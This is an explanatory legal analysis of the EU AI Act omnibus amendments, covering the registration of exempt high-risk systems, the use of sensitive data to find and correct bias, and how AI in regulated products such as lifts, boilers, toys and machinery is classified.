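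The European Commission proposed to keep the duty to document the assessment but remove the duty to register. It would have deleted Article 49(2), Section B of Annex VIII and the reference to registration in Article 6(4). The summary at the start of the proposal understates this change as "reducing the registration burden".

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU left both articles unchanged and deleted only points 7 and 9 of Section B. In the 2024 list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, point 7 was a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. Point 9 was a list of the member states in which the system was on the market, in service or otherwise available.

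Seven items remain, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which gives the wording in force since July 2026:

- the provider's name and contact details
- the details of anyone who submits the entry on the provider's behalf
- the details of the provider's authorised representative, if it has one
- the system's trade name and any other reference needed to identify it
- its intended purpose
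- the condition or conditions in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies
- its status, such as on the market or recalled.

The public can therefore still see that a provider has exempted a system and which condition it relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies or where the system is available. Providers of high-risk systems must still list the countries where their systems are available.

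The public never had access to the entries for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control. Article 49(4) puts them in a restricted part of the database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries never included the condition or the summary of grounds, so they lose only the list of countries. Article 49(4) still refers to point 9, which no longer exists.

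A provider must register a system before placing it on the market, so the duty probably does not cover exempt tools already on sale when Article 6(3) starts to apply in December 2027.

### An example: sorting job applications by format

Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts job applications by file format. The tool puts scanned pages in one folder, so staff can run text recognition on them, and text files in another. It does not assess the applications' content, and every application reaches a recruiter.

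The tool falls within an Annex III area because employers use it in recruitment. But sorting files by format is a narrow procedural task, and the tool does not evaluate the applicants, so the provider can reasonably consider it not high-risk.

Under all three texts, the provider must write this reasoning down before it sells the tool. A good assessment would describe what the tool does, name the condition and explain why the tool does not profile anyone. It would also consider the effects of the tool's mistakes. For example, a recruiter might overlook a misfiled application, so the provider could explain how the tool reports files that it can't classify.

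The three texts differ in what the provider must then file and publish.

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assessment before sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment available to national authorities on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry in the EU database | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public can see the provider, the tool and its purpose | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public can see the condition ("narrow procedural task") | Yes | No | Yes |
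| Public can see a summary of the reasons | Yes | No | No |
| Public can see the countries where the tool is available | Yes | No | No |

The missing summary hardly matters for this tool, because the purpose and the condition explain the exemption well enough. It matters more if the provider develops the tool further. A new version that rejects applications in the wrong format would influence who gets an interview, and the provider would struggle to argue that it is still exempt. If the tool also scores applicants on their work experience, it profiles them and is certainly high-risk.

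A provider might miss this change, or ignore it, and leave "sorting job applications" and "narrow procedural task" in the database. This shorter entry gives outsiders much less to check. Under the 2024 text, the provider would also have had to give its reasons, for instance that every application reaches a recruiter, and an employer using the tool could have seen that this was no longer true.

### The cost of registration

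The European Commission estimated that registration would take a company no more than two and a half hours on average. This included understanding the requirements, registering the provider and uploading the details of its systems. At €40 an hour, the cost came to €100 per company.

To estimate how many companies would benefit, the Commission started from the same 222,750 companies as in its AI literacy estimate. It applied the assumptions from its quality management estimate and arrived at 7,425 companies with systems in high-risk areas. It then assumed that at most 20% of these, or 1,485 companies, could use the exemption. Dropping registration would therefore save up to €148,500 a year, about 0.05% of even the lowest estimate for the whole omnibus (€297.2 million).

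The Commission gave no source for the 20%. It also counted the saving as yearly, although a provider registers each system only once and then keeps the entry up to date. But two and a half hours may be too little for a company that asks a lawyer to check what it publishes about its legal position. These problems matter little, because even if all 7,425 companies exempted a system, the total saving would be less than €750,000.

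The adopted text saves providers even less. They must still read the rules, register themselves and describe the system. They can leave out only a short summary of an assessment that they must write anyway and a list of countries that they presumably know. The Commission itself described the information in the entry as readily available to the provider.

Cost is therefore a poor reason for dropping the entry. The proposal's other reason was that exempt systems pose no significant risk, so requiring providers to register them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden". But providers make that risk assessment themselves, and one purpose of the entry is to let others question it. The argument works for systems that providers have classified correctly, but nobody can tell which those are without some way of checking.

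### Could authorities find exempt systems without the database?

Under the proposal, outsiders would have had no routine way of knowing that a provider had exempted a system. If a recruitment tool was missing from the database, they could not have told from its absence whether it was exempt, outside Annex III, or a high-risk system that the provider had unlawfully failed to register.

The Commission answered that providers would still have to document their assessments and that national authorities could still ask for them. This is a real safeguard, since a provider without a convincing assessment would struggle to justify its exemption. But an authority has to know about a system before it can ask, and it might learn of one from advertising, a competitor or a complaint. Complaints seem unreliable in hiring, because rejected applicants often do not know what software the employer used, and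 the Act's duty to tell people about the use of a high-risk system does not cover exempt systems.

An authority can search the database for exempt systems in, say, recruitment and ask for the assessments that look doubtful. Under Article 80, authorities are expected to use the database in this way when they check how providers have classified their systems. The entries also show how often providers rely on each condition. That could be useful to the Commission, which can add, change or remove conditions through delegated acts if it has concrete and reliable evidence for doing so.

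The database will not catch every provider, because one that knowingly misclassifies a system might not register it either. Failing to register is itself a breach, however, and is easier to prove than a wrong classification. The database is probably more useful against providers that honestly underestimate the risks of their own products.

Removing points 7 and 9 slows this work. An authority can no longer read the provider's reasons in the database, so it has to request the full assessment or guess from the system's purpose whether the exemption is plausible. It also cannot tell from the entry whether the system is available in its country.

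### Who argued for keeping the entry

The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, made the most detailed case for keeping this duty. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the general aim of reducing paperwork but recommended keeping registration, since systems in these areas could still pose significant risks. It said that without registration, providers would be less accountable and would be tempted to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". In a news release on the opinion, the authorities added that providers might do so to avoid public scrutiny.

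They also said the public could use the entries to learn why a provider considered its system harmless. Companies could use them to check an exempt system before buying it and to manage its risks while using it. National authorities, including those that protect fundamental rights, would know that the system existed. A provider that had to publish its reasoning would also have to consider its reputation.

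The European Parliament took the same position in March. In its amendments, published as *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), it called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It rejected the Commission's change to Article 6(4) and proposed deleting only points 7 and 9 of Section B instead of the whole section. The adopted regulation uses the same wording for the annex, and its recital 22 repeats Parliament's justification almost word for word.

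According to that recital, the shorter entry strikes a better balance without undermining protection. This is convincing for the authorities, because they can still find a system and ask for the assessment behind it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request documents through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work.

The data protection authorities' argument about the public and companies buying AI is now weaker, because it depended largely on the provider's published reasons, which Parliament and the Council removed. A company that wants to know why a tool is exempt must now ask the provider, and Article 6(4) gives only national authorities a right to an answer. A large employer can make seeing the assessment a condition of the contract, but a small one may learn only that the tool performs a "narrow procedural task". A rejected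 applicant has even less chance of finding out more.

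## When may sensitive personal data be used to find and correct bias?

Sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, may be used to find and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. Since 27 July 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act has allowed providers and deployers of any AI system or model to use such data for this purpose. The 2024 text gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed widening the permission and relaxing the test for using it. Parliament and the Council accepted the wider permission but kept the strict test.

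### Why a bias test needs sensitive data

Checking whether a system treats two groups differently usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. A bank, for example, cannot compare loan refusals by ethnicity without knowing its applicants' ethnicity. But Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, generally forbids organisations to process certain sensitive data. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, the ban covers data on race or ethnicity, health, genes, sex life, sexual orientation, political views, religious and similar beliefs, and union membership, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. It does not cover sex or age, so organisations can test for bias against women or older people under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

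Keeping sensitive data out of a system does not prevent bias, because other data can stand in for it. A postcode or first language, for example, can stand in for ethnicity. For this reason, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes removing or ignoring sensitive attributes as an ineffective remedy.

Article 9 has exceptions, but the most obvious one, explicit consent, often fails because consent counts only if people are free to refuse. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that job applicants may feel pressured to agree, so an employer generally cannot rely on their consent. Article 9(2)(g) also allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only with a basis in EU or national law, so a company cannot decide for itself that its bias test qualifies.

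### The exception in the 2024 text

Article 10(5) of the 2024 text gave providers of high-risk systems that legal basis. It accompanied their duty to examine training, validation and testing data for bias and to correct what they found, as van Bekkum explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024). *It's complicated* (2025) treats the provision as an example of the Act giving providers rights as well as burdens.

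The exception originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* compares a bank that develops a tool for mortgage decisions with a company that runs a dating app. The bank could presumably have used the exception, because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use. The dating company could not, even if its app was biased. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as an employer that had bought a hiring tool, could not use it either.

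Article 10(5) never applied. It was one of the high-risk rules due to start on 2 August 2026, and the omnibus deleted it on 27 July. If it had stayed among them, it would have been postponed too, and providers could not have relied on it to prepare their systems for December 2027. Article 4a is in Chapter I of the Act, which already applies. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explained in recital 9 that Article 4a starts early so that providers can do this preparatory work.

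### Who may use the data, and on what conditions

Paragraph 1 of Article 4a covers providers of high-risk systems and largely repeats the old exception. Paragraph 2 is new and covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

| | 2024 text | Proposal | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Where strictly necessary | Where necessary | Where strictly necessary |
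| Deployers of high-risk systems | No exception | Where necessary and proportionate | Where strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other systems and models | No exception | Where necessary and proportionate | Where strictly necessary |

In every case the organisation must also meet six conditions:

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for finding and correcting the bias.
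- (b) Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organisation takes state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (for example, replacing names with codes).
- (c) Only authorised people with confidentiality obligations have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- (d) No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- (e) The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
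- (f) Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Paragraph 2 also covers only bias that is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Parliament and the Council singled out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. If an authority retrains a tool on decisions that the tool shaped, an early bias can reinforce itself. The dating company could now use the exception if it showed that the bias it suspected was likely to have one of these effects. A company whose music app is slightly worse at predicting one group's tastes probably could not use it.

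Paragraph 2 does not require anyone to test for bias, but an organisation that never tests may still breach discrimination law if its system disadvantages a protected group. Once the high-risk rules start, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias.

The rest of the GDPR continues to apply. For example, an organisation must still tell people what it does with their data and have a legal ground under Article 6, which the GDPR requires for all personal data. Matheson's *EDPB-EDPS publishes opinion on AI Digital Omnibus proposal* reports that the data protection authorities wanted more certainty about how the exception fits with Articles 6 and 9. Recital 9 ties the exception to Article 9(2)(g) but does not mention Article 6, so it is safest to identify a separate ground under Article 6.

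### From "strictly necessary" to "necessary" and back

In its proposal, the European Commission argued that systems that are not high-risk can also cause discrimination. That is a reason to let more organisations use the exception, but it does not explain why the test should be weaker, and the recital on Article 4a gave no other reason. The sentence meant to apply the six conditions to the newly covered organisations also lacked a verb, so it was unclear what they had to comply with.

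The change of wording might have made little difference to the choice between real and synthetic data, because condition (a) was in all three texts. "Strictly" matters more for which sensitive data an organisation may use, about how many people and for how long. IAPP calls the strict test a high legal hurdle and says organisations must constantly check whether they still need the data.

In their joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS supported extending the exception in principle. In their news release, they recommended limiting it to defined situations in which the possible harm from bias was "sufficiently serious". According to Matheson, they also asked for the strict test to be restored and for examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify using sensitive data. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the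 strict test was meant particularly to prevent broad or abusive use of the exception for such systems.

Parliament's amendments in March included a stricter test, and the final text restored the word "strictly" in both paragraphs. The authorities got one example in recital 9, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. They got less on seriousness, because the adopted text lists the relevant kinds of harm but doesn't say how bad the harm must be.

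The EDPB and EDPS also wanted confirmation that data protection authorities would remain the main supervisors of this processing, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 4a does not mention supervision, but Article 2(7) of the Act keeps data protection law in force, so these authorities can still investigate.

### A city tests its permit tool

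Suppose a city buys a tool to score applications for market-stall permits and refuses those with low scores. The tool is not high-risk, so paragraph 2 applies to the city as its deployer. The city received 2,600 applications last year and did not record anyone's ethnicity.

Complaints suggest that the tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. The city should start with the data it has, which show that it refused 27% of applications from four districts where many members of the minority live and 14% of those from elsewhere. The gap is a reason to look further, but it does not prove ethnic bias, because applicants from those districts may differ in other ways and many of them do not belong to the minority.

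Before it collects ethnicity data, the city must show that the suspected bias is of a kind the rules cover. This should be easy, because refusing people a permit along ethnic lines can deprive them of a living and may be unlawful discrimination. The city must also explain why other data would not be enough. It could test whether the tool reacts to names by submitting made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name, but this would not show how the tool treats the combinations of facts found in real applications. If the city already had anonymised results by ethnic group, it would have to try those first.

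The city must then limit the data to what the test needs, which here means ethnicity but not religion or health. It records its reasons, restricts access to two analysts and sets a six-month retention period, from 1 March to 31 August. It would probably also need a data protection impact assessment, parts of which some deployers can reuse under the AI Act.

Article 4a does not oblige applicants to disclose their ethnicity, so the city sends them a voluntary questionnaire. Of the 2,600 applicants, 2,000 answer, and the city links their answers to its decisions.

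| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 240 of 1,600 refused (15%) | 120 of 400 refused (30%) |
| Complete applications | 140 of 1,400 refused (10%) | 60 of 300 refused (20%) |
| Incomplete applications | 100 of 200 refused (50%) | 60 of 100 refused (60%) |

The minority's refusal rate is twice as high, partly because more of its applications were incomplete. But a gap remains when the city compares only complete applications.

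To decide whether this is discrimination, a court would look at all the circumstances, including whether the city had a legitimate aim and pursued it proportionately, as He and colleagues explain. Galdón-Clavell (2026) notes in *Applied and Filtered* that EU law has no equivalent to a common US benchmark for hiring, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The city approved 70% of the minority's applications and 85% of the majority's, a ratio of 82%, so the tool would narrowly pass the US benchmark even though it refuses the minority twice as often.

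The city also has to rule out chance. A standard approximation given by He and colleagues puts the margin of error for a rate *p* among *n* people at 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), at 95% confidence. For the minority's complete applications, *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 300, so the margin is about 4.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore likely between 15.5% and 24.5%, well above the majority's 10%. With only 30 complete applications, the margin would be about 14 points, and the city could not rule out chance. Strict necessity therefore cannot mean using as few people's data as possible, because a test that is too small exposes sensitive data without answering the question. Another weakness is that the 600 applicants who did not reply may differ from those who did.

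The city then finds that the tool deducts points from people who have lived at their address for less than two years, which has nothing to do with running a stall. Condition (d) prevents the city from sending its table of applicants to the supplier, but the city can run a corrected version of the tool on its own computers. Recital 69 of the Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), recommends this general approach of bringing the algorithm to the data. On complete applications, the corrected version refuses 10% of the majority and 11% of the minority, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

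If the city confirms on 15 June that the correction works, it must delete the ethnicity data then, even though the retention period runs until 31 August. If the supplier has not fixed the tool by 31 August, the city must still delete the data, so too short a retention period could leave the bias uncorrected. If the test had found no bias, the city would no longer have needed the data and should have deleted them. It can keep the overall refusal rates, provided they don't identify anyone.

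### How serious are the risks?

The most direct objection is that more organisations will now hold sensitive data. Any company or public authority that develops or uses AI could now use the exception, and might then lose the data in a breach or be tempted to use them for something else. The law clearly prohibits such reuse. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that a company that collected sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then reused them for other purposes would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR. Good design can help to enforce the prohibition. For example, the auditing tool in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) keeps protected characteristics separate from the system that scores applicants.

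Outside checks are weaker for uses that are not high-risk. A provider of a high-risk system must document how it manages its data and carry out a conformity assessment. The city in the example writes its own justification, and Article 4a does not require it to show this to anyone before it starts. A data protection authority can demand the records and punish a breach, but probably only after a complaint or an inspection. Parliament and the Council could have required organisations to notify an authority first. That would have made abuse easier to spot, but it would also have added paperwork, which the law is meant to reduce.

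Condition (a) is awkward for a different reason, because it requires an organisation to show that other data would not work. Realistic synthetic data about an ethnic group usually have to be modelled on real data about that group, which the organisation lacks. The wording helps a little, because the organisation need only show that other data would be ineffective, not that using them is impossible. It remains unclear whether it must try synthetic data or can just explain why they would fail. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which discusses a draft of the original Act, warns that leaving providers to interpret "necessity" without guidance could lead to inconsistent practice and weaker data protection. The joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law that the Commission and the EDPB have been preparing would be the natural place to settle this.

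Many organisations may prefer not to test for bias at all, though these objections assume they will be eager to collect sensitive data. He and colleagues worked with InfoJobs, a large recruitment platform, which used only age and gender in its trial because ethnicity and similar data would have required more complex compliance work. That was before the omnibus, but the six conditions are just as demanding now, and an organisation covered by paragraph 2 can avoid them by not testing.

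That would be a loss, because deployers can find bias that providers miss. Galdón-Clavell audited a public employment agency in Barcelona where staff chose shortlists using a supplier's search tool. Across about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies, men and women did equally well overall. For mid-salary jobs, however, women were shortlisted at only 79% of the comparison group's rate. The gap could have come from the tool, the staff or both, so a supplier that tested only its own software might have found nothing wrong. The agency could not examine the tool's matching logic, and 14.5% of its records lacked the candidate's country of origin. The audit strongly supports giving deployers their own exception, though gender data did not require one.

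### Testing without seeing the data

He and colleagues developed a way to test for bias without letting the employer or its auditor hold readable sensitive data. After a hiring decision, an independent body asks candidates for the data and turns each answer into a number. It adds a random number, sends the sum to the employer and keeps only the negative of the random number. If the answer is 2 and the random number is 57, the employer gets 59 and the independent body keeps −57. Neither number reveals the answer by itself. A secure computation combines them without showing the answer to either side, and outputs only the results for each group.

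The trial covered almost 1.8 million applications in about 46 minutes, which showed that the method can handle a large platform's data. But InfoJobs simulated the independent body itself, so the trial did not show whether candidates would trust such a body with data on their ethnicity. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, which is a lot for a small company or a town. Because condition (b) requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, authorities may come to expect such methods from large organisations first. How condition (d) applies when an outside body collects the data is less certain. The method avoids that question by relying on candidates' consent instead of the AI Act's exception.

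He and colleagues also identified a gap in the 2024 text and the proposal. They read the exception as covering only the data used to train, validate and test a system, not the monitoring of its results after release. This gap matters because bias can change over time. In Barcelona, for example, the gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

The adopted text seems to close the gap for only some organisations. Paragraph 2 refers to bias in general, so the city can test a tool that is already in use, but paragraph 1 still refers to the rules on data sets in Article 10. On a narrow reading, the provider of a high-risk hiring tool could use ethnicity data to test the tool before selling it but not to monitor it afterwards, while an employer using the same tool could use such data to monitor it. Parliament and the Council probably did not intend this. Until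 the Commission or a court clarifies the point, a provider that wants to monitor ethnic bias after sale may have to rely on candidates' consent or on tests that its customers run themselves.

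## When does AI inside a product count as high-risk, and which law governs it?

AI inside a product is high-risk if safety depends on it and EU law normally requires an outside body to assess that kind of product before sale. For most such products, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly, on top of the product's own safety law. The omnibus made machinery an exception by moving it to Section B of Annex I, so the rules for AI in machines will come from the Machinery Regulation instead.

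These changes were not in the Commission's proposal; Parliament and the Council added them during the negotiations. The talks halted in late April 2026 because the two institutions disagreed over which products should leave the AI Act's direct control.

### The two-part test

The omnibus kept both conditions in Article 6(1) but changed how to read them: the AI must be a safety component of an Annex I product, or such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The most detailed guide so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which interprets the 2024 text. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, with a final version promised by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. No final version seems to have appeared by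 early December. The final guidelines will have to take account of the omnibus, which was published in the Official Journal the day after the consultation closed.

According to the draft, it makes no difference whether the AI comes built into the product or arrives later as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. AI in household products can be high-risk too, although the Commission expects that most AI in thermostats, washing machines and televisions will not be.

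Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The draft still treats such a product as meeting the condition about outside assessment, because the law has singled it out for stricter scrutiny. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change the classification of its AI just by picking a different procedure.

The new Article 6(1c) narrows this condition. Any product with a Wi-Fi chip comes under the EU's radio equipment law, which is listed in Annex I and sometimes requires an outside assessment because a device might interfere with other signals. An assessment required only for that reason no longer counts. The draft guidelines also excluded radio risks, but they treated fundamental rights as relevant alongside health and safety. Article 6(1c) mentions only health and safety, so on its wording a product that needs an outside assessment solely for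 privacy reasons would not meet the condition either.

### What is a safety component?

Under the 2024 definition, a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of people or property. The adopted text of Article 3(14) keeps both criteria and specifies that a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

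In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that they changed the definition because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems qualified, and because it risked making more systems high-risk than the danger justified. They add that a system does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documentation and marketing. A company that advertises a feature as preventing accidents will therefore struggle to deny later that the feature has a safety function. The draft guidelines list typical safety functions, such as detecting abnormal behaviour, identifying worn parts that could hurt someone, or triggering a safe stop.

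A provider has less control over the other route, because it depends on what happens when the system fails. The European Commission counts wrong outputs, delays and a gradual loss of accuracy as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical. Serious psychological trauma can be enough, but inconvenience or a purely financial loss is not.

Some product laws define "safety component" themselves, but the draft says these definitions are irrelevant under the AI Act. For example, a part that is not a safety component under lift law can still be one under the AI Act.

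The new definition is close to how the draft guidelines interpret the old one. Its main effect is to make that interpretation binding, which guidelines cannot do.

### Optimisation and convenience

Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But Article 6(1b) makes such AI a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

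The two paragraphs can conflict because one considers a system's purpose and the other considers the harm it could cause. For example, a system intended only to save fuel could still poison someone if it fails. Article 6(1b) takes precedence in that case because it begins with "notwithstanding", so the potential harm determines whether the system is high-risk.

The exclusion can therefore change the result only when a system's failure would damage property without endangering anyone, because Article 3(14) mentions property and Article 6(1b) does not. If a system has no safety purpose and its failure would endanger neither people nor property, it was never a safety component under Article 3(14). If its failure would endanger people, Article 6(1b) overrides the exclusion.

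| What failure of an optimisation system would endanger | Under Article 3(14) alone | With Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Safety component | Safety component |
| Property only | Safety component | Probably not a safety component |
| Neither | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |

Suppose a heating system's AI wrongly lets an empty house freeze, and the pipes burst. Under Article 3(14) alone, that risk could make the AI a safety component, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it. A lawyer could argue that "health and safety" in Article 6(1b) is short for the longer phrase in the definition, which includes property. Parliament and the Council may have left out "property" by mistake.

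The exclusion still gives providers a clear sentence to show an over-cautious customer or assessor. But providers may recognise their product in Article 6(1a) and stop reading. Recital 7 makes this mistake easier to make, because it applies the words "non-safety related" only to quality control and so seems to exclude all optimisation and automation. The article is narrower, and it prevails over the recital.

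AI that schedules lift maintenance to reduce downtime may fall under the exclusion. But because the exclusion contains the word "solely", it does not apply if the AI is also meant to find worn brakes before they fail.

### A lift door, a boiler and a talking toy

The first case is an AI system that decides when a lift's doors close and detects anything in the way. The draft guidelines use this example and conclude that the system may be a safety component even if the manufacturer describes it as a way to move people faster, because a malfunction could injure someone. The manufacturer cannot rely on Article 6(1a), because Article 6(1b) overrides it. EU lift law requires a notified body to be involved, so the system is high-risk. AI that only chooses the floor where an empty lift waits would not be high-risk, because its failure would only make people wait longer.

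Whether an AI energy optimiser in a gas boiler is high-risk depends on what it controls. The Commission compares two examples. One adjusts combustion, and it is a safety component if the boiler's design means that a failure could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. The other learns when the household wants heating, and it is not a safety component because its failure leads only to discomfort or higher bills. Because gas boilers also need an outside assessment, the combustion system is high-risk. The manufacturer could probably avoid that classification by fitting an independent cut-off that keeps the boiler safe whatever the AI does.

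A chatbot in a connected toy is the hardest case to classify. Its purpose is to entertain or teach, so it has no safety function. The nearest example in the draft is an AI system that recommends music in a toy, which is not a safety component because a bad recommendation isn't dangerous. A chatbot can do more harm, since it might say something deeply disturbing or encourage a child to try something dangerous, and either could count as a failure that endangers health.

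The toy's maker would have to argue that such answers are only a theoretical possibility. That is plausible for a toy that picks from a few hundred approved replies, but much less so for one that runs on a large language model and can produce almost any text. But the definition does not fit every worry about these toys, because it is hard to say that anything has failed when a child becomes too attached to a chatbot that works as its maker intended.

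For its AI to count as high-risk, the toy must also need an outside safety assessment. The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation requires one in some cases, and its recital 15 confirms that a maker's option to rely on standards instead does not affect the AI's classification. A check on the toy's Wi-Fi connection would not count. An open-ended chatbot in a toy that needs an outside safety assessment is probably high-risk, but it would help if the final guidelines settled the point.

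### Why the talks broke down

By April 2026, Parliament and the Council had agreed on the new dates for the high-risk rules but still disagreed about AI in products that have their own safety laws. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported that the session on 28 April was the second and last one planned.

Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which would have taken AI in those products out of the Act's directly applicable rules. Industry groups supported the move, according to The Next Web (2026), as did Germany, according to Conventus Law. Their main argument was that manufacturers would be regulated twice. A maker of medical devices, for example, already has to manage risks, document its product and have it assessed under medical device law, and the AI Act adds its own version of each task. Cars were already in Section B, although press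 reports listed connected cars among the disputed products.

The Council resisted, and the talks collapsed at around 2 a.m., according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The original start date of 2 August 2026, then about three months away, remained in place. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of Parliament, said that companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos" and that Big Tech was probably celebrating.

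The strongest reason for keeping products under the AI Act is that product laws were not designed for the ways AI goes wrong. Recital 37 of the adopted text lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. A law written for cables and motors is unlikely to cover training data in much detail. The argument against is that a specialist in medical devices may judge a diagnostic tool better than a specialist in AI, and that a second set of paperwork may add little safety.

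In the deal of 7 May, Parliament secured the change it wanted only for machinery. The other eleven entries in Section A, including medical devices, toys and lifts, stayed there. For these products, the adopted text provides both a way to remove duplicate duties and guidance on combining the remaining ones.

The recitals reflect both sides of the argument. Recital 37 says that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, while recital 5 gives minimising duplication as an aim. On machinery, recital 42 says only that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". It justifies the special treatment by the "specific nature" of machinery and its sector, but does not explain why medical devices or lifts are different. Germany's large machine-building industry may be part of the explanation. The Commission's estimate of savings does not help explain the difference either, because it covered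 only the proposal.

### How the machinery change works

The Machinery Regulation has been in Section B since 27 July 2026. Under Article 2(2), only a few parts of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The main one is Article 6(1), so the Act still determines which AI systems in machines are high-risk, but no longer what their providers must do. The other parts include the new rules on real-world testing and the provisions that link the Act to product laws.

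The Commission must use delegated acts to write requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation for AI systems such as a camera system that detects a person near an industrial robot and stops the robot. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for AI in other products.

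EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will not need separate assessments of the safety component under the AI Act and the complete machine under machinery law.

Until AI standards specific to machinery exist, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards, which give the same presumption of conformity. While neither set exists, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. They cannot put off the rest of their compliance work until 2028, because the Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, as Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* points out.

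Machinery is more firmly linked to the AI Act than some older Section B products are. For example, when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on civil aviation, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account. The omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation but set no deadline for new rules.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that moving machinery out of Section A puts it in a "two-year limbo", and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. The limbo is mostly a result of the general postponement, since the high-risk rules would not have applied to machinery before August 2028 even if it had stayed in Section A. The move adds a different risk. If the Commission missed its deadline, machinery law would lack the new AI requirements, and the AI Act's own requirements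 would not apply in their place. Standards could not fill that gap, because they only help a manufacturer show that it meets a requirement.

Workers could also lose some protection even if the Commission is on time, because the AI Act's duties on deployers are not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in machinery law. Under Article 26(2), a hospital that uses a high-risk medical device will have to put competent people in charge of overseeing it, but a factory that uses a high-risk safety system in a robot will not have this duty under the Act. Read literally, Article 2(2) also removes the general AI literacy duty for systems like the factory's. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it does not deal specifically with AI oversight.

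The AI Act's fines do not apply to these systems either. Penalties will instead depend on each member state's rules for breaches of machinery law.

### Removing duplicate duties for other products

Article 2(13) offers a narrower solution for products that stayed in Section A by allowing the Commission to limit specific AI Act duties for high-risk AI in them. The product law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty does, and the limit must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

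The Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight, and the duties in Articles 17 to 25, which fall mainly on providers, importers and distributors. It cannot limit the duties of deployers in Article 26. By 2 August 2027, a year before the rules start for these products, it must adopt delegated acts that specify which systems benefit, which duties are limited, how far and on what conditions. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months but cannot amend it.

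Medical device law, for example, already requires manufacturers to manage risks throughout a product's life. If the Commission finds that this protects patients as well as Article 9 of the AI Act does, it can limit the Article 9 duty for AI in those devices. Limiting Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for bias, would be harder unless medical device law contained an equally specific requirement.

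A delegated act that removed protection against bias without replacing it would probably breach both conditions. Because the first condition refers to health, safety *or* fundamental rights, someone could argue that a product law with excellent safety rules meets it even if that law does nothing about discrimination. But the product law has to be compared with the particular duty the Commission wants to limit, and the second condition protects the Act as a whole.
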